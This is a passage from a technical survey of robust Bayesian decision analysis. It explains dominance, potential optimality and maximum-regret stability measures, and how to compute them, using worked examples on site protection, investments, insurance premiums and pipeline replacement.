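One action dominates another if it is at least as good for every input pair and better for at least one. An action is nondominated if no other action dominates it, and potentially optimal if it is the best of all, ties included, for at least one input pair. These two properties can differ, as an example with more choices for the owner shows. The average cost of each choice depends only on x = pL, which ranges from 4 to 30 and has a nominal value of 12.

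| Action | Average cost | Best when | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 10 | x is 11 or more | No |
| Same protection from a dearer contractor | 12 | Never | Yes |
| Barrier that stops three quarters of the damage | 8 + x/4 | Never | No |
| Sandbags that stop half the damage | 4.5 + x/2 | x is between 9 and 11 | No |
| No protection | x | x is 9 or less | No |

The barrier is nondominated but not potentially optimal. It beats full protection when x is below 8, beats going without when x is above 10.7, and beats sandbags when x is above 14, but it does not beat all three at any value of x.

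An action can also be potentially optimal but dominated, though this requires a tie. Suppose the owner learns that p is at least 0.11 and L at least 100, so x is at least 11. When x is exactly 11, sandbags and full protection each cost 10, so sandbags are potentially optimal. At every other pair of p and L, sandbags cost more, so full protection dominates them. Since neither the potentially optimal set nor the nondominated set contains the other, Ríos Insua looked for actions in both. A decision maker who knew the exact inputs would choose a potentially optimal action, and there is no reason to choose a dominated one.

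The barrier fails only because the owner has one site and must take one action. With many identical sites, the owner could fully protect three quarters of them and leave the rest unprotected, at an average cost of 7.5 + x/4 per site, which is 0.5 cheaper than the barrier for every x.

### Six investments

Ríos Insua illustrated the method with an example adapted from a textbook by Simon French. A broker must put money into exactly one of six investments, a₁ to a₆. Each pays out after a year, and the amount depends on whether financial market activity is very low, low, medium or high. Seven payoffs are possible. The broker gives no exact numbers except the 1 and 0 that fix the utility scale.

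| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of very low activity | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability of low activity | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of medium activity | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of high activity | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Utility of the best payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of the second | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utility of the third | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Utility of the fourth | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Utility of the fifth | 0.60 | 0.75 |
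| Utility of the sixth | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Utility of the worst | 0 | 0 |

The broker also judges that a very low or low market is at least as likely as a medium or high one, so the first two states have a combined probability of at least 0.50. A medium market has a probability of at least 0.10, so the probability of a high market can't exceed 0.40, although the table allows up to 0.60. The intervals for the second, third and fourth payoffs overlap, so order constraints keep them in their proper order.

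The expected utility of an investment is the sum of four products, each an uncertain probability times an uncertain utility. Ríos Insua found that a₁, a₂, a₄ and a₆ are nondominated and potentially optimal. This eliminates only a₃ and a₅, leaving the broker with four investments to choose from.

Bounds this wide rarely determine which option is better. Suppose two investments are added to the example. One always pays the fifth-best amount, so its expected utility is between 0.60 and 0.75. The other pays the best amount in a very low or low market and the worst amount otherwise. Under the bounds above, its expected utility is between 0.50 and 0.80, so neither dominates the other.

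### A framework for testing the current choice

The broker in that example has no preferred action, but most analyses already have a recommended one, and it is useful to ask which alternatives could beat it. Ríos Insua and French addressed this question in *A framework for sensitivity analysis in discrete multi-objective decision-making* (1991). They pointed out that people keep revising their inputs as they come to understand what their judgments imply. In *Sensitivity analysis in statistical decision theory* (1997), Ríos Insua, Martin and colleagues developed a general framework for statistical decisions in which both the utility function and the prior can change. The five actions in the owner's table can illustrate the framework's three steps, with full protection as the current choice.

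1. Discard the bad actions. The dearer contractor goes because full protection dominates it, and the barrier goes because it is never best.
2. Among the rest, find the actions that could tie with the current choice for first place. Sandbags can, at x = 11. Going without can't. It costs the same as full protection at x = 10, but sandbags cost only 9.5 there, so the owner would move to sandbags before ever reaching that point.
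3. Find the smallest change in the inputs that makes a rival overtake the current choice. Here x has to fall from 12 to 11. If only one input changes, either p or L must fall by 8.3%. If both change, a fall of 4.3% in each is enough, to about 0.115 and 95.7.

The third step extends the 1960s search for the nearest troublesome prior to include utilities. An owner who tested p and L one at a time would have thought the choice about twice as secure as it is, which is why the framework varies all the inputs together.

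Varying everything at once takes a lot of computation. In *Improving an optimization-based framework for sensitivity analysis in multi-criteria decision-making*, Proll, Salhi and Rios Insua (2001) noted that this could keep people from using the 1991 version in a decision conference, where a group needs results almost immediately. They looked for ways to solve fewer optimization problems and tried an alternative based on distances.

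### Preferences that are only partly ordered

Bounding a utility still requires the decision maker to give numbers. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, required less. The decision maker ranks some pairs of outcomes, leaves others unranked, and compares the strength of some of these preferences by saying which of two exchanges would be the bigger improvement. The class of utilities contains every function that fits these statements, and a set of probability distributions represents the decision maker's beliefs.

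The owner's site has four possible outcomes, from best to worst: nothing spent and nothing lost, protection paid for, property damaged, and people injured. Suppose the owner gives no numbers but says that the step from injury to damage matters most, the step from damage to paying matters less, and the step from paying to spending nothing matters least. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so the three steps add up to 1. The smallest step is therefore less than a third, so paying for protection has a utility above 2/3. The largest step is more than a third, so property damage has a utility above 1/3.

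Jansen and colleagues use a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to test whether such statements are consistent. The program finds the largest margin by which a utility function can satisfy every strict statement at once. If the margin is positive, the statements are consistent. Here it is 1/6, reached by a utility function with steps of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Potential optimality carries over, since an action is admissible if it is best for at least one compatible pair of probability and utility functions. Jansen and colleagues added stricter versions. Suppose an event at an unprotected site always injures someone, and the probability p of an event is between 0.05 and 0.20. Leaving the site unprotected has an expected utility of 1 − p, and protecting it has an expected utility of 1 − s, where s is the smallest utility step. Protecting is therefore better when s is below p.

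- Both actions are best for some pair.
- Both also pass when a single utility function must make the action best for every probability. Protecting passes with s = 0.04, and going without passes with s = 0.25.
- Neither passes when a single probability must make the action best for every utility function, because s can be anything between 0 and 1/3.
- Neither is best for every pair.

So if the owner could specify s more precisely, the doubts about p would not matter. While s stays this vague, even the most precise estimate of p within its interval would not settle the decision.

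### How much dominance leaves undecided

Four of the broker's six investments were nondominated, as were three of the owner's five actions. When a decision can vary continuously, such as how high to build a wall, the nondominated set is often an interval. In *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions*, Ruggeri (2009) proposed choosing the nondominated action with the smallest relative error.

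The filter can also remove a good compromise. Over the owner's whole range of x, the barrier never costs more than 5.5 above the best action. The maximum is 6 for full protection, 9.5 for sandbags and 20 for going without. The barrier has the smallest maximum regret of the five actions, but the framework's first step removes it because it is never the best.

Like a test of whether the best action changes, dominance ignores the size of a loss. If the owner can choose only between full protection and none, dominance rules out neither action when x lies between 9.9 and 10.1, where the wrong one costs at most 0.1 more than the right one. It also rules out neither when x lies between 4 and 30, where the wrong one can cost 20 more. Jansen and colleagues describe a rule by Danielson and Ekenberg (1998) that does account for size. Under this rule, one action is preferred to another only if its advantage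 is at least t at every input pair. If t is minus the owner's tolerance, requiring the chosen decision to meet the rule against every rival is exactly the maximum regret test.

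## Maximum regret as the measure of stability, 1995 to 2009

By the early 1990s, statisticians could describe an imprecise prior or utility function in detail, but they had no agreed way to measure how the imprecision affected a decision. Four measures were available, and an example from Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates them. A coin lands heads with a probability p between 0.28 and 0.70, and a player must take one of six bets. At a nominal p of 0.5, the best bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, for an expected payoff of 2.5. In the table, d is this bet, and each maximum or minimum is taken over every pair of a prior and a utility function in the classes.

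| Measure | Formula | Value for the chosen bet |
|---|---|---|
| Range of expected utility | max ψ(d; u, p) − min ψ(d; u, p) | 2.70 − 2.28 = 0.42 |
| Worst-case expected utility | min ψ(d; u, p) | 2.28 |
| Distance between best actions | largest distance between the best actions at any two input pairs | the best bet changes at p = 0.4 and at p = 2/3 |
| Maximum regret | max [ψ(d\*; u, p) − ψ(d; u, p)] | 2.88 − 2.28 = 0.60 |

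The 2.88 is the expected payoff of the best bet when p is 0.28, which pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Because bets are not numbers, an analyst can only count how often the best bet changes in this example. When the action is a number, such as an estimate or the height of a wall, the analyst can measure how far the best action moves by the width of the interval that contains all the best actions. Arias, Hernández and colleagues write in *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions* that statisticians commonly used that width as their measure of robustness.

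### Wide ranges and small regrets

The range of a decision's average cost can be wide even when its maximum regret is zero. Suppose a storm would close the road to the owner's site and cost 1,000 in lost business, whether or not the site is protected. Let L be 100 and p lie between 0.11 and 0.20. The average cost of protecting then runs from 120 to 210, a range of 90. The road closure adds the same amount to the average cost of every action, and protecting is the best action for every p in this interval, so its maximum regret is zero.

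The range can also be zero when the decision is questionable. In the original example, protecting costs exactly 10 at every input pair, yet its maximum regret is 6.

Varying the utilities makes the range even less reliable. A class that contains both a utility function and its double has a wide range for no good reason, since the two express the same preferences. In the 2009 paper on choosing among nondominated actions, Ruggeri and three co-authors, led by José Pablo Arias-Nicolás, credit a 1998 paper with showing that range-based measures can mislead when the loss function varies. (A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed.)

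The best action can also change often even when keeping the same action throughout would lose very little. Suppose five equally good repair crews are based at the 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometer marks of a coast road. The owner must sign with one crew before knowing where along the road the work will be. Each crew charges 10 plus 0.05 per kilometer traveled. The best crew changes four times as the work site moves from one end of the road to the other, but the middle crew's maximum regret is only 0.10.

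Under the Γ-maximin rule, where Γ stands for the class of priors, the player chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the coin example this is a bet that pays 2.35 for certain. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces the idea to Robbins in 1951. The rule reduces to ordinary expected utility if the class contains a single prior, and to Wald's rule if it contains every prior. As a test of stability, the worst case has the same flaw as the range, because the analyst never compares the chosen action with its alternatives at the same inputs.

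### The posterior regret rule

Zen and DasGupta in 1993, and Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and Vidakovic in 1995, applied regret to the distributions that remain after the data are in. Gómez-Déniz (2009), in *Some Bayesian Credibility Premiums Obtained by Using Posterior Regret Γ-Minimax Methodology*, gives their definitions, here in slightly simplified notation:

posterior regret of a under π = ρ(π, a) − ρ(π, a\*)

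Here π is a prior in the class, ρ(π, a) is the posterior expected loss of action a under π, and a\* is the action that minimizes this expected loss. The posterior regret Γ-minimax action minimizes the largest posterior regret over the class.

An example from Ruggeri and his co-authors shows how this differs from guarding against the worst expected loss. An analyst must estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. Three priors are acceptable. After the data, they give means of 0, 1 and 0.5 for the quantity, with variances of 10, 0.1 and 5. The expected loss of an estimate a is its squared distance from the mean plus the variance:

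- under the first prior, a² + 10
- under the second, (a − 1)² + 0.1
- under the third, (a − 0.5)² + 5

The first prior always gives an expected loss of at least 10, so it determines the worst case, and the worst-case rule chooses that prior's mean, 0. Regret leaves out the variances, which the analyst's choice cannot change, so only the squared distances from the means remain. The largest of these is smallest at 0.5, halfway between the lowest and highest means. With squared error, the posterior regret action is always the midpoint between those two means.

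Gómez-Déniz used the result to set insurance premiums. In one standard model, the fair premium for a policyholder with k claims in t years is (a + k)/(b + t), where a and b describe the insurer's prior. Suppose b is 10, a is between 1 and 3, and the policyholder has made two claims in five years. The fair premium is then between 0.20 and 0.33 claims a year, and the rule sets it at 0.27, the fair premium for a = 2. When the class of priors is formed by varying one parameter over an interval, the posterior regret action is always the best action for some prior in the class. Gómez-Déniz counts this as an advantage over the worst-case rule, which does not guarantee it.

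An analyst can also compute regret before the data arrive, for a whole plan of what to do after each possible result. With a single prior, this recommends the same actions as computing regret afterward. With a class of priors it may not, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) shows for worst-case loss and another example from Ruggeri and his co-authors shows for regret. The example has two priors for the probability of success in a single trial. If the trial succeeds, the action with the smallest maximum posterior regret is to estimate the probability at 0.611, but the plan with the smallest maximum regret beforehand estimates it at 0.617. An analyst who tests a decision with the data already in hand needs the posterior version.

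More data shrink the maximum regret faster than they shrink the distance between the best actions. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, compared three of the measures as the number of observations grows. In their simplest case, an analyst estimates an average without knowing exactly how to weigh overestimates against underestimates. Four times as much information halves the distance between the best actions under different weightings, and cuts both the maximum regret and the range of expected loss to a quarter.

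More data does not always reduce maximum regret, however. Abraham and Cadre also considered a dam that costs 10 per meter of height, with flood damage of 100 for each meter of water over the top. They simulated 100 observations of peak water levels and let the loss function vary around the nominal one. The best height ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 meters across these loss functions. The nominal choice, 4.5 meters, had a maximum regret of 19.5, compared with a nominal expected cost of about 65. Further observations would barely change these figures, because the best height depends on the loss function even when the distribution of floods is known exactly. To reduce the regret, the decision maker would have to narrow the class of loss functions.

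### Utilities have no natural scale

Doubling every utility doubles every regret, so the maximum regret over a class of several utility functions depends on how the analyst scales them relative to one another.

Suppose an event at the owner's site has a probability of 0.1 and would injure one person. Full protection costs 10 and prevents the injury. A warning system costs 4.5 and halves the chance of injury. The owner would pay between 50 and 400 to avoid an injury, with a nominal value w of 100. At that value, the warning system is the chosen decision because it costs 9.5 on average, while full protection and doing nothing each cost 10. The owner can measure regret in money, or divide by w to measure it in injuries.

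| Action | Maximum regret in money | Maximum regret in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 5 (at w = 50) | 0.100 (at w = 50) |
| Warning system | 14.5 (at w = 400) | 0.040 (at w = 50) |
| Neither | 30 (at w = 400) | 0.075 (at w = 400) |

Both columns represent the same preferences. With regret measured in money, the chosen decision's regret is largest when injuries matter a great deal, and full protection is the minimax regret decision. With regret measured in injuries, the chosen decision's regret is largest when injuries matter little, and that decision is itself the minimax regret decision. An owner who wanted to narrow the class would look into the upper end of w if measuring in money and the lower end if measuring in injuries.

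The usual remedy is the 0-to-1 scale. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) describes this scale, which divides each function's regrets by the difference between its highest and lowest values. This is also a choice of unit. The worst outcome here is an injury despite the warning system, so the divisor is w + 4.5, and the results are close to those in the injuries column. Adding a worse outcome to the list would change the divisor.

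The choice of scale causes no difficulty when only the probabilities vary, because changing the scale multiplies every regret by the same number and the owner can adjust the tolerance to match. When utilities vary too, the analyst needs a unit that means the same thing to the decision maker under every utility function in the class. Money is a sensible unit for an owner who will have to pay for any improvement. Where money does not fit, the analyst can fix two reference outcomes and ask the decision maker to accept the gap between them as the unit. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes software that ties each part of a user's utility function to a pair of such outcomes. The analyst still has to choose a unit in either case, and should state it along with the maximum regret.

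### Absolute and relative losses

Ruggeri and his co-authors objected to regret rules for another reason. In their example with three priors, the regret rule chooses 0.5. If the second prior is right, the best estimate is 1, with an expected loss of 0.1, while 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.35, which is 250% more. The worst-case rule does worse still, since choosing 0 raises the expected loss by 1,000%. They proposed dividing each regret by the best action's expected loss:

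sensitivity of a under π = [ρ(π, a) − ρ(π, a\*)] ÷ ρ(π, a\*)

The "least sensitive" action minimizes the maximum of this ratio. In the example, that action is 10/11, or about 0.91, and its expected loss is never more than 8.26% above the best. If the least sensitive action is unique, it is also nondominated.

The ratio is the same in every unit, which removes the problem of scale. The warning system's relative regret at w = 400 is 145%, whether the owner counts money or injuries. But the ratio depends on the choice of zero. If the owner also owes 90 in property tax whatever happens, the best action at w = 400 costs 100 instead of 10. The regret is still 14.5, but that is now only 14.5% of the best expected cost, even though the tax has no bearing on the choice. In expected utility theory, a utility function has no natural zero or unit.

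The least sensitive action, 10/11, also adds 0.83 to the expected loss if the first prior is right, more than three times the regret rule's maximum of 0.25. This is small next to an expected loss of 10, but a decision maker who cares about expected loss has no reason to discount it because of its relative size.

The regret and least-sensitivity criteria often differ little in practice. In the single-trial example, the plan chosen by worst-case loss had a maximum sensitivity of 14.4%, against 3.5% for both the regret plan and the least sensitive plan. Ruggeri and his co-authors also estimated an average count from ten observations with a mean of 20. The regret rule gave 16.23 and the least sensitive action was 16.20, with maximum relative increases of 49.8% and 45.5% respectively.

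A larger difference appeared in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to an Optimal Replacement Policy for Gas Pipelines* (2015), in which Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues wanted to rank eight types of cast iron pipe by how urgently a city should replace them. They had six years of leak records and estimates derived from the judgments of 14 experts. They considered every prior that matched the quartiles of the experts' estimates, and used squared error as the loss.

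The eighth type, wide pipes buried deep under streets, covered less than 3 kilometers and had leaked three times. The best estimate of its yearly leak rate per kilometer lay between 0.050 and 0.133, depending on the prior. The regret rule gave the midpoint, 0.091, which ranked the type fourth. The least sensitive estimate was 0.062, which ranked it seventh. Under the worst prior for the midpoint, the rate is almost certainly close to 0.051, and the smallest possible expected loss is close to zero. The midpoint is then more than five standard deviations from the best estimate, and its expected loss is about 28 times the smallest possible. For the least sensitive estimate, the distance is less than one and a half standard deviations.

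These ratios are so large in large part because some priors in a quantile class are nearly certain, and under those almost any estimate has an expected loss many times the smallest possible. For one type of pipe, even the least sensitive estimate had an expected loss up to 46 times the best. Extra judgments from the experts mattered more than the choice of rule. When Arias-Nicolás and colleagues matched seven quantiles of the experts' estimates instead of three, both rules put the eighth type's rate at 0.111 and ranked it third, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two other types. The possible best estimates for the eighth type narrowed to between 0.096 and 0.126. Both earlier figures fall outside that range, though the regret rule's was closer.

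### Averaging over the class

An orthodox Bayesian would reject the maximum altogether. Someone unsure of the inputs should put a probability distribution on them too, and then average. Adversarial risk analysis, which a later section covers, treats an opponent's utilities and beliefs in this way. The average regret of an action d is

average regret of d = average of ψ(d\*; u, p) − average of ψ(d; u, p)

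The first term does not depend on d, because d\* is whichever action is best at each input pair. The action with the smallest average regret is therefore the one with the highest average expected utility. Its average regret is the expected value of perfect information about the inputs, which is the average gain in expected utility from choosing after learning their exact values instead of choosing now. If the chosen decision is not the best on average, its average regret is this value plus the amount by which its average expected utility falls below the highest.

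Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how to compute the value of perfect information for single inputs and for all inputs together, and the value of a proposed study, whose expected benefit the analyst can compare with its cost. The value of perfect information also separates frequent errors from expensive ones. *Better Informing Decision Making with Multiple Outcomes Cost-Effectiveness Analysis under Uncertainty* compared two care programs, valuing each program's outcomes in dollars over 10,000 simulated sets of inputs. In one scenario usual care was better on average, although the other program was better in 4,905 of the sets. The average regret of choosing usual care was $3,172 per participant.

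The averages depend on the distribution. The figure of 0.6 for protecting assumes equal weights, so an owner with no credible distribution would learn little from it. Averaging regrets across utility functions also requires a common scale, so the normalization problem affects the average as well as the maximum.

Maximum regret doesn't reflect how likely a loss is. A decision that loses 6 in one case in a thousand has the same maximum regret as one that loses 6 half the time. Average regret can hide a rare large loss, since a decision that always loses 0.6 has the same average regret as one that loses 600 in one case in a thousand. An analyst who has a distribution can report more than either number. Sainfort and Jalal (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Decision Models*, proposed calculating the probability that the recommended option beats the next best by at least a given amount,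 and then varying the amount. The owner could do the same for losses. With equal weights, protecting loses something in 27% of cases, more than 3 in 9%, and more than 5 in 1%.

An orthodox Bayesian also objects to choosing by minimax regret because the chosen action may not be the best under any set of probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example. The barrier in the previous section is another, since it had the smallest maximum regret of the owner's five actions but was never the best. The objection does not apply to the test, which uses maximum regret only to check a decision already chosen by expected utility.

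The two approaches can also be combined. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) covers models where data can inform some inputs but never settle others. The analyst uses one prior for the inputs that the data can inform and allows every possible prior for the rest. For each value of the inputs in the first group, the analyst finds the largest regret over the second group, then averages these regrets using the prior. Suppose the owner has enough repair records to treat every L between 80 and 150 as equally likely, but knows only the interval for p. For a given L, the regret of protecting is largest at p = 0.05, where it equals 10 − 0.05L. This regret averages 4.25 over L, compared with 0.6 from averaging over both inputs and 6 from taking the maximum over both.

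### Setting a tolerance

The simplest tolerance is a share of the expected utility. In the throat cancer study, Felli and Hazen found that knowing all the inputs would add 6.07 weeks to the expected 108, a share of 5.6%, which seemed significant to them. They were unsure about pairs of inputs worth around 3%, thought anything smaller was marginal at best, and left the final judgment to the decision maker. They were judging an average regret, but a decision maker can limit the maximum regret in the same way. A share of expected utility makes sense for weeks of life, which have a natural zero. For a site owner, fixed costs such as property tax change the expected utility but not the regret, so a share of some meaningful gap is safer. If the most the owner could lose is 100, a maximum regret of 5 is 5% of that loss, with or without the tax.

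A risk-averse decision maker can set the tolerance in money by using certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of an action is the sure amount that the decision maker considers just as good as the action. An owner who faces a loss L of 100 and has the exponential utility function from the previous section with c = 0.01 considers going without protection at p = 0.05 as bad as a sure cost of 8.24, although it costs 5 on average. Protecting costs 10, so its regret in money is 1.76. At p = 0.20, going without is as bad as a sure cost of 29.54, so its regret is 19.54. Rescaling the utility function leaves these figures unchanged, and the owner can compare them with the figures for other values of c. A risk-neutral owner (c = 0) has a regret of 5 for protecting at p = 0.05 and 10 for going without at p = 0.20. Over both values of c, the maximum regret is 5 for protecting and 19.54 for going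 without.

The cost of gathering more information can also set the tolerance. The value of perfect information about the input pairs cannot exceed the chosen decision's maximum regret, whatever distribution the owner puts on them. If the maximum regret is 6, a survey of p and L that costs 7 cannot be worth buying. If the cheapest useful survey costs 3, the owner can accept any decision with a maximum regret of 3 or less, because no survey could be worth more than it costs. The tolerance is smaller when one survey serves many decisions. If the owner has 40 sites that share the same p and L, it falls from 3 to 3/40 = 0.075 per site.

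## Computing and estimating maximum regret

At each input pair, the analyst has to find the best action before working out how much the chosen one loses. Maximum regret is therefore a maximum inside another maximum. The order of the two doesn't matter, so the analyst can take the rival actions one at a time:

maximum regret of a = max over actions b of { max over pairs (u, p) of [ψ(b; u, p) − ψ(a; u, p)] }

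As before, ψ is expected utility. The list of actions b includes a itself, so the result is never negative. The expression in braces is the pairwise maximum regret of a against b, which is the most expected utility that switching from a to b could gain. Testing a chosen decision against m alternatives takes m of these calculations. Finding the minimax regret decision takes one calculation for each ordered pair of actions.

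### One imprecise input

Suppose first that the utilities are exact and the class of priors is the set of all distributions satisfying some linear constraints, such as bounds on probabilities or a ranking of two states. Each rival's expected advantage is then a linear function of the probabilities, so a computer can find its maximum quickly by linear programming.

Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, work through an example with three states and five actions. The third state has probability at most 0.3 and is no more likely than the first. These constraints define a class of distributions with four corners, or extreme points, which are the distributions that are not mixtures of other members. If the nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best action is a₁, which yields 6, 3 and 1 in the three states. The table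 gives each other action's expected advantage over a₁ at the four corners.

| Rival | Payoffs | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 2, 7, 4 | −4 | 4 | −1.9 | 1.3 | 4 |
| a₃ | 5, 1, 8 | −1 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| a₄ | 5, 4, 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| a₅ | 1, 2, 6 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The maximum regret of a₁ is 4, relative to a₂. Every entry in the last row is negative, so a₁ dominates a₅. The same calculation gives maximum regrets of 4, 6, 3 and 5 for a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅, so a₄ is the minimax regret decision.

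The analyst needs to check only the corners of the class, because every other distribution in it is a weighted average of them. A rival decision's advantage over the chosen one at any distribution in the class is the same weighted average of its advantages at the corners, so it can't exceed the largest of those.

The same reasoning applies when the probabilities are exact and the utilities are imprecise. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier solve one linear program for each pair of actions. If the only constraints are a lower and an upper bound on each outcome's utility, the linear program is unnecessary. Regret is largest when every outcome that the rival makes more likely than the chosen action does is at its upper bound and every other outcome is at its lower bound.

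For example, take the bounds from the broker's problem in an earlier section and suppose two investments have known chances of each payoff.

| Payoff | Utility bounds | Chance under the chosen investment | Chance under the rival | Utility that favors the rival most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third best | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Fifth best | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sixth best | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
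| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

At these utilities, the rival is worth 0.66 and the chosen investment 0.57, so the pairwise maximum regret is 0.09. Subtracting the chosen investment's lowest possible expected utility, 0.55, from the rival's highest, 0.69, gives 0.14. This is too large because it uses a utility of 0.60 for the sixth payoff in one investment and 0.30 in the other, although the broker has only one utility function. The difference is still an upper bound, so if it is within the tolerance, the decision passes and the analyst can stop. But the bound can be very loose. In the earlier example where a storm also closes the road, it is 89 for an action whose maximum regret is zero.

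Comparing actions at the same inputs can eliminate more of them than comparing their whole ranges of expected utility. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, studied six responses to an invasive crayfish in Sweden that might have survived the winter. They had bounds on the probability that it was still there, the chance that trial fishing would detect it, the success rate of each response and the weights of four objectives. They computed expected utilities at the extreme values of all these inputs, which took seconds. Comparing each response's whole range of expected utility eliminated two responses. When they fixed the prior and detection probabilities at each extreme combination and compared the ranges again, they eliminated a third response. They warn that the computation needed grows quickly for larger problems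 of this kind.

Fast calculation matters most in software that asks users about their preferences, such as the product recommendations described earlier, because the software must recompute the regrets after every answer. *RIGA* (2023) describes one such procedure, which ends with the user's preferred solution if the tolerance is zero.

### Both inputs imprecise

When both inputs vary, as in the broker's problem, a rival's advantage is a sum of products of probabilities and utilities. Ríos Insua called this form bilinear, because it is linear in either set of inputs when the other is fixed.

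The maximum is still at a corner of each class. For any input pair, the advantage is linear in p when u is fixed, so moving p to some corner of its class doesn't lower it. With p fixed at that corner, the advantage is linear in u, so moving u to some corner doesn't lower it either. The site owner, who has p between 0.05 and 0.20 and L between 80 and 150, has four pairs of corners to check.

| p | L | Advantage of not protecting (10 − pL) | Advantage of protecting (pL − 10) |
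|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 6 | −6 |
| 0.05 | 150 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.20 | 80 | −6 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 150 | −20 | 20 |

The largest entries, 6 and 20, are the maximum regrets of protecting and of not protecting found in the opening section.

The argument holds only if any value of p can occur with any value of L. Suppose the owner believes that frequent events can't also be the most severe, so that L is at most 200 − 600p. The set of allowed pairs still has four corners, and the largest regret of not protecting at these corners is 6. But at p = 1/6 and L = 100, which is on an edge between two corners, the regret is 6.67.

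Checking only the corners can also miss actions that are best elsewhere. In an earlier section, sandbags were the best of the owner's five actions when pL was between 9 and 11. At the four corners, pL is 4, 7.5, 16 and 30, so sandbags are never best there. An analyst who checks only the corners gets every maximum regret right but could wrongly conclude that sandbags are never worth buying.

Twenty utilities with separate bounds have more than a million corners, but the analyst doesn't need to list them all. If at least one class is simple, the analyst can list the corners of that class and solve a linear program over the other class at each one. When both classes are complicated, the problem is hard in general. El Housni, Foussoul and Goyal (2021), in *LP-based Approximations for Disjoint Bilinear and Two-Stage Adjustable Robust Optimization*, proved that for bilinear programs over two separate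 sets, even getting within some fixed factor of the maximum is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every such problem would therefore also solve many famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

El Housni and colleagues also describe a way around the difficulty for some classes of problems. They replace each product of two variables with a new variable, which gives a linear program whose maximum is never below the true one. If a rival's advantage in this relaxed problem is within the tolerance, so is its true advantage. They guarantee how close the two maxima are only for problems with nonnegative constraints of a particular form, but an older technique they build on produces relaxations for bilinear programs in general.

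### Contaminated priors

For some classes, the pairwise maximum has a formula. Write D(s) for the rival's advantage over the chosen action in state s, and D₀ for the average of D(s) under the nominal prior. In the contamination class, a share ε of the prior can be any distribution at all. The worst case puts that whole share on the state where the rival's advantage is largest:

pairwise maximum regret = (1 − ε) × D₀ + ε × (largest D(s) over states)

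When L is 100, going without protection has an advantage of −90 if the event occurs and 10 if it doesn't, and D₀ is −2. The formula gives −2(1 − ε) + 10ε, or 12ε − 2, so protecting remains the best action until ε exceeds 1/6. At ε = 0.2, protecting has a maximum regret of 0.4, reached at p = 0.096. With a tolerance of 3, ε can be as large as 5/12.

The neighbor's offer to store goods, from the section on Savage, has an advantage over protecting of −198 or 22, depending on the state, with D₀ = −4.4. The formula gives 26.4ε − 4.4, which also reaches zero at ε = 1/6. Above that value, the maximum regret of protecting grows 2.2 times as fast with the offer as without it. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.88 with the offer and 0.4 without.

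If utilities are also imprecise, the analyst applies the formula at each corner of the class of utilities and keeps the largest result. If L can be as low as 80, the maximum regret of protecting at ε = 0.2 without the neighbor's offer is 2.32.

### Classes of priors after new data

Bayes' theorem divides each state's weight by the total probability of the data. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, write the posterior as such a ratio, with a numerator and denominator that are both linear in the prior. A rival decision's posterior advantage is therefore also a ratio of two linear functions, and maximizing it is a linear-fractional program.

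For the owner's forecast, with its warning rates of 80% before events and 20% otherwise, the advantage of going without protection after a warning at L = 100 is

[0.8p × (−90) + 0.2(1 − p) × 10] ÷ [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

To find the largest value, the analyst guesses a number t and checks whether the ratio can exceed it. It can if 0.8p(−90 − t) + 0.2(1 − p)(10 − t) is positive for some p in the class, and this expression is linear in p. If the owner admits any p from 0.01 to 0.20, the expression is at most 0.024 for t = 6, so the maximum regret is more than 6. For t = 6.2, it is at most −0.017, so the maximum regret is less than 6.2. Further guesses give a maximum regret of 6.12. Kadane and Srinivasan use a similar method to find the range of the best estimate over a class of priors. They minimize a linear function for a given t and then solve for the t that makes the minimum zero.

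The maximum is again at a corner, here p = 0.01, because the linear expression is largest at a corner for every t. Data can also make a decision much more secure. Before the forecast, protecting is the best action until the contamination share exceeds 1/6, and after a warning it remains best until the share exceeds 0.77.

### Neighborhoods of a model

Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, start from the probabilities that the analyst has after using the data, and ask what happens if those are somewhat wrong. They consider every distribution p whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the analyst's distribution p₀ is at most C:

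KL(p, p₀) = sum over states of p(s) × ln[p(s) / p₀(s)] ≤ C

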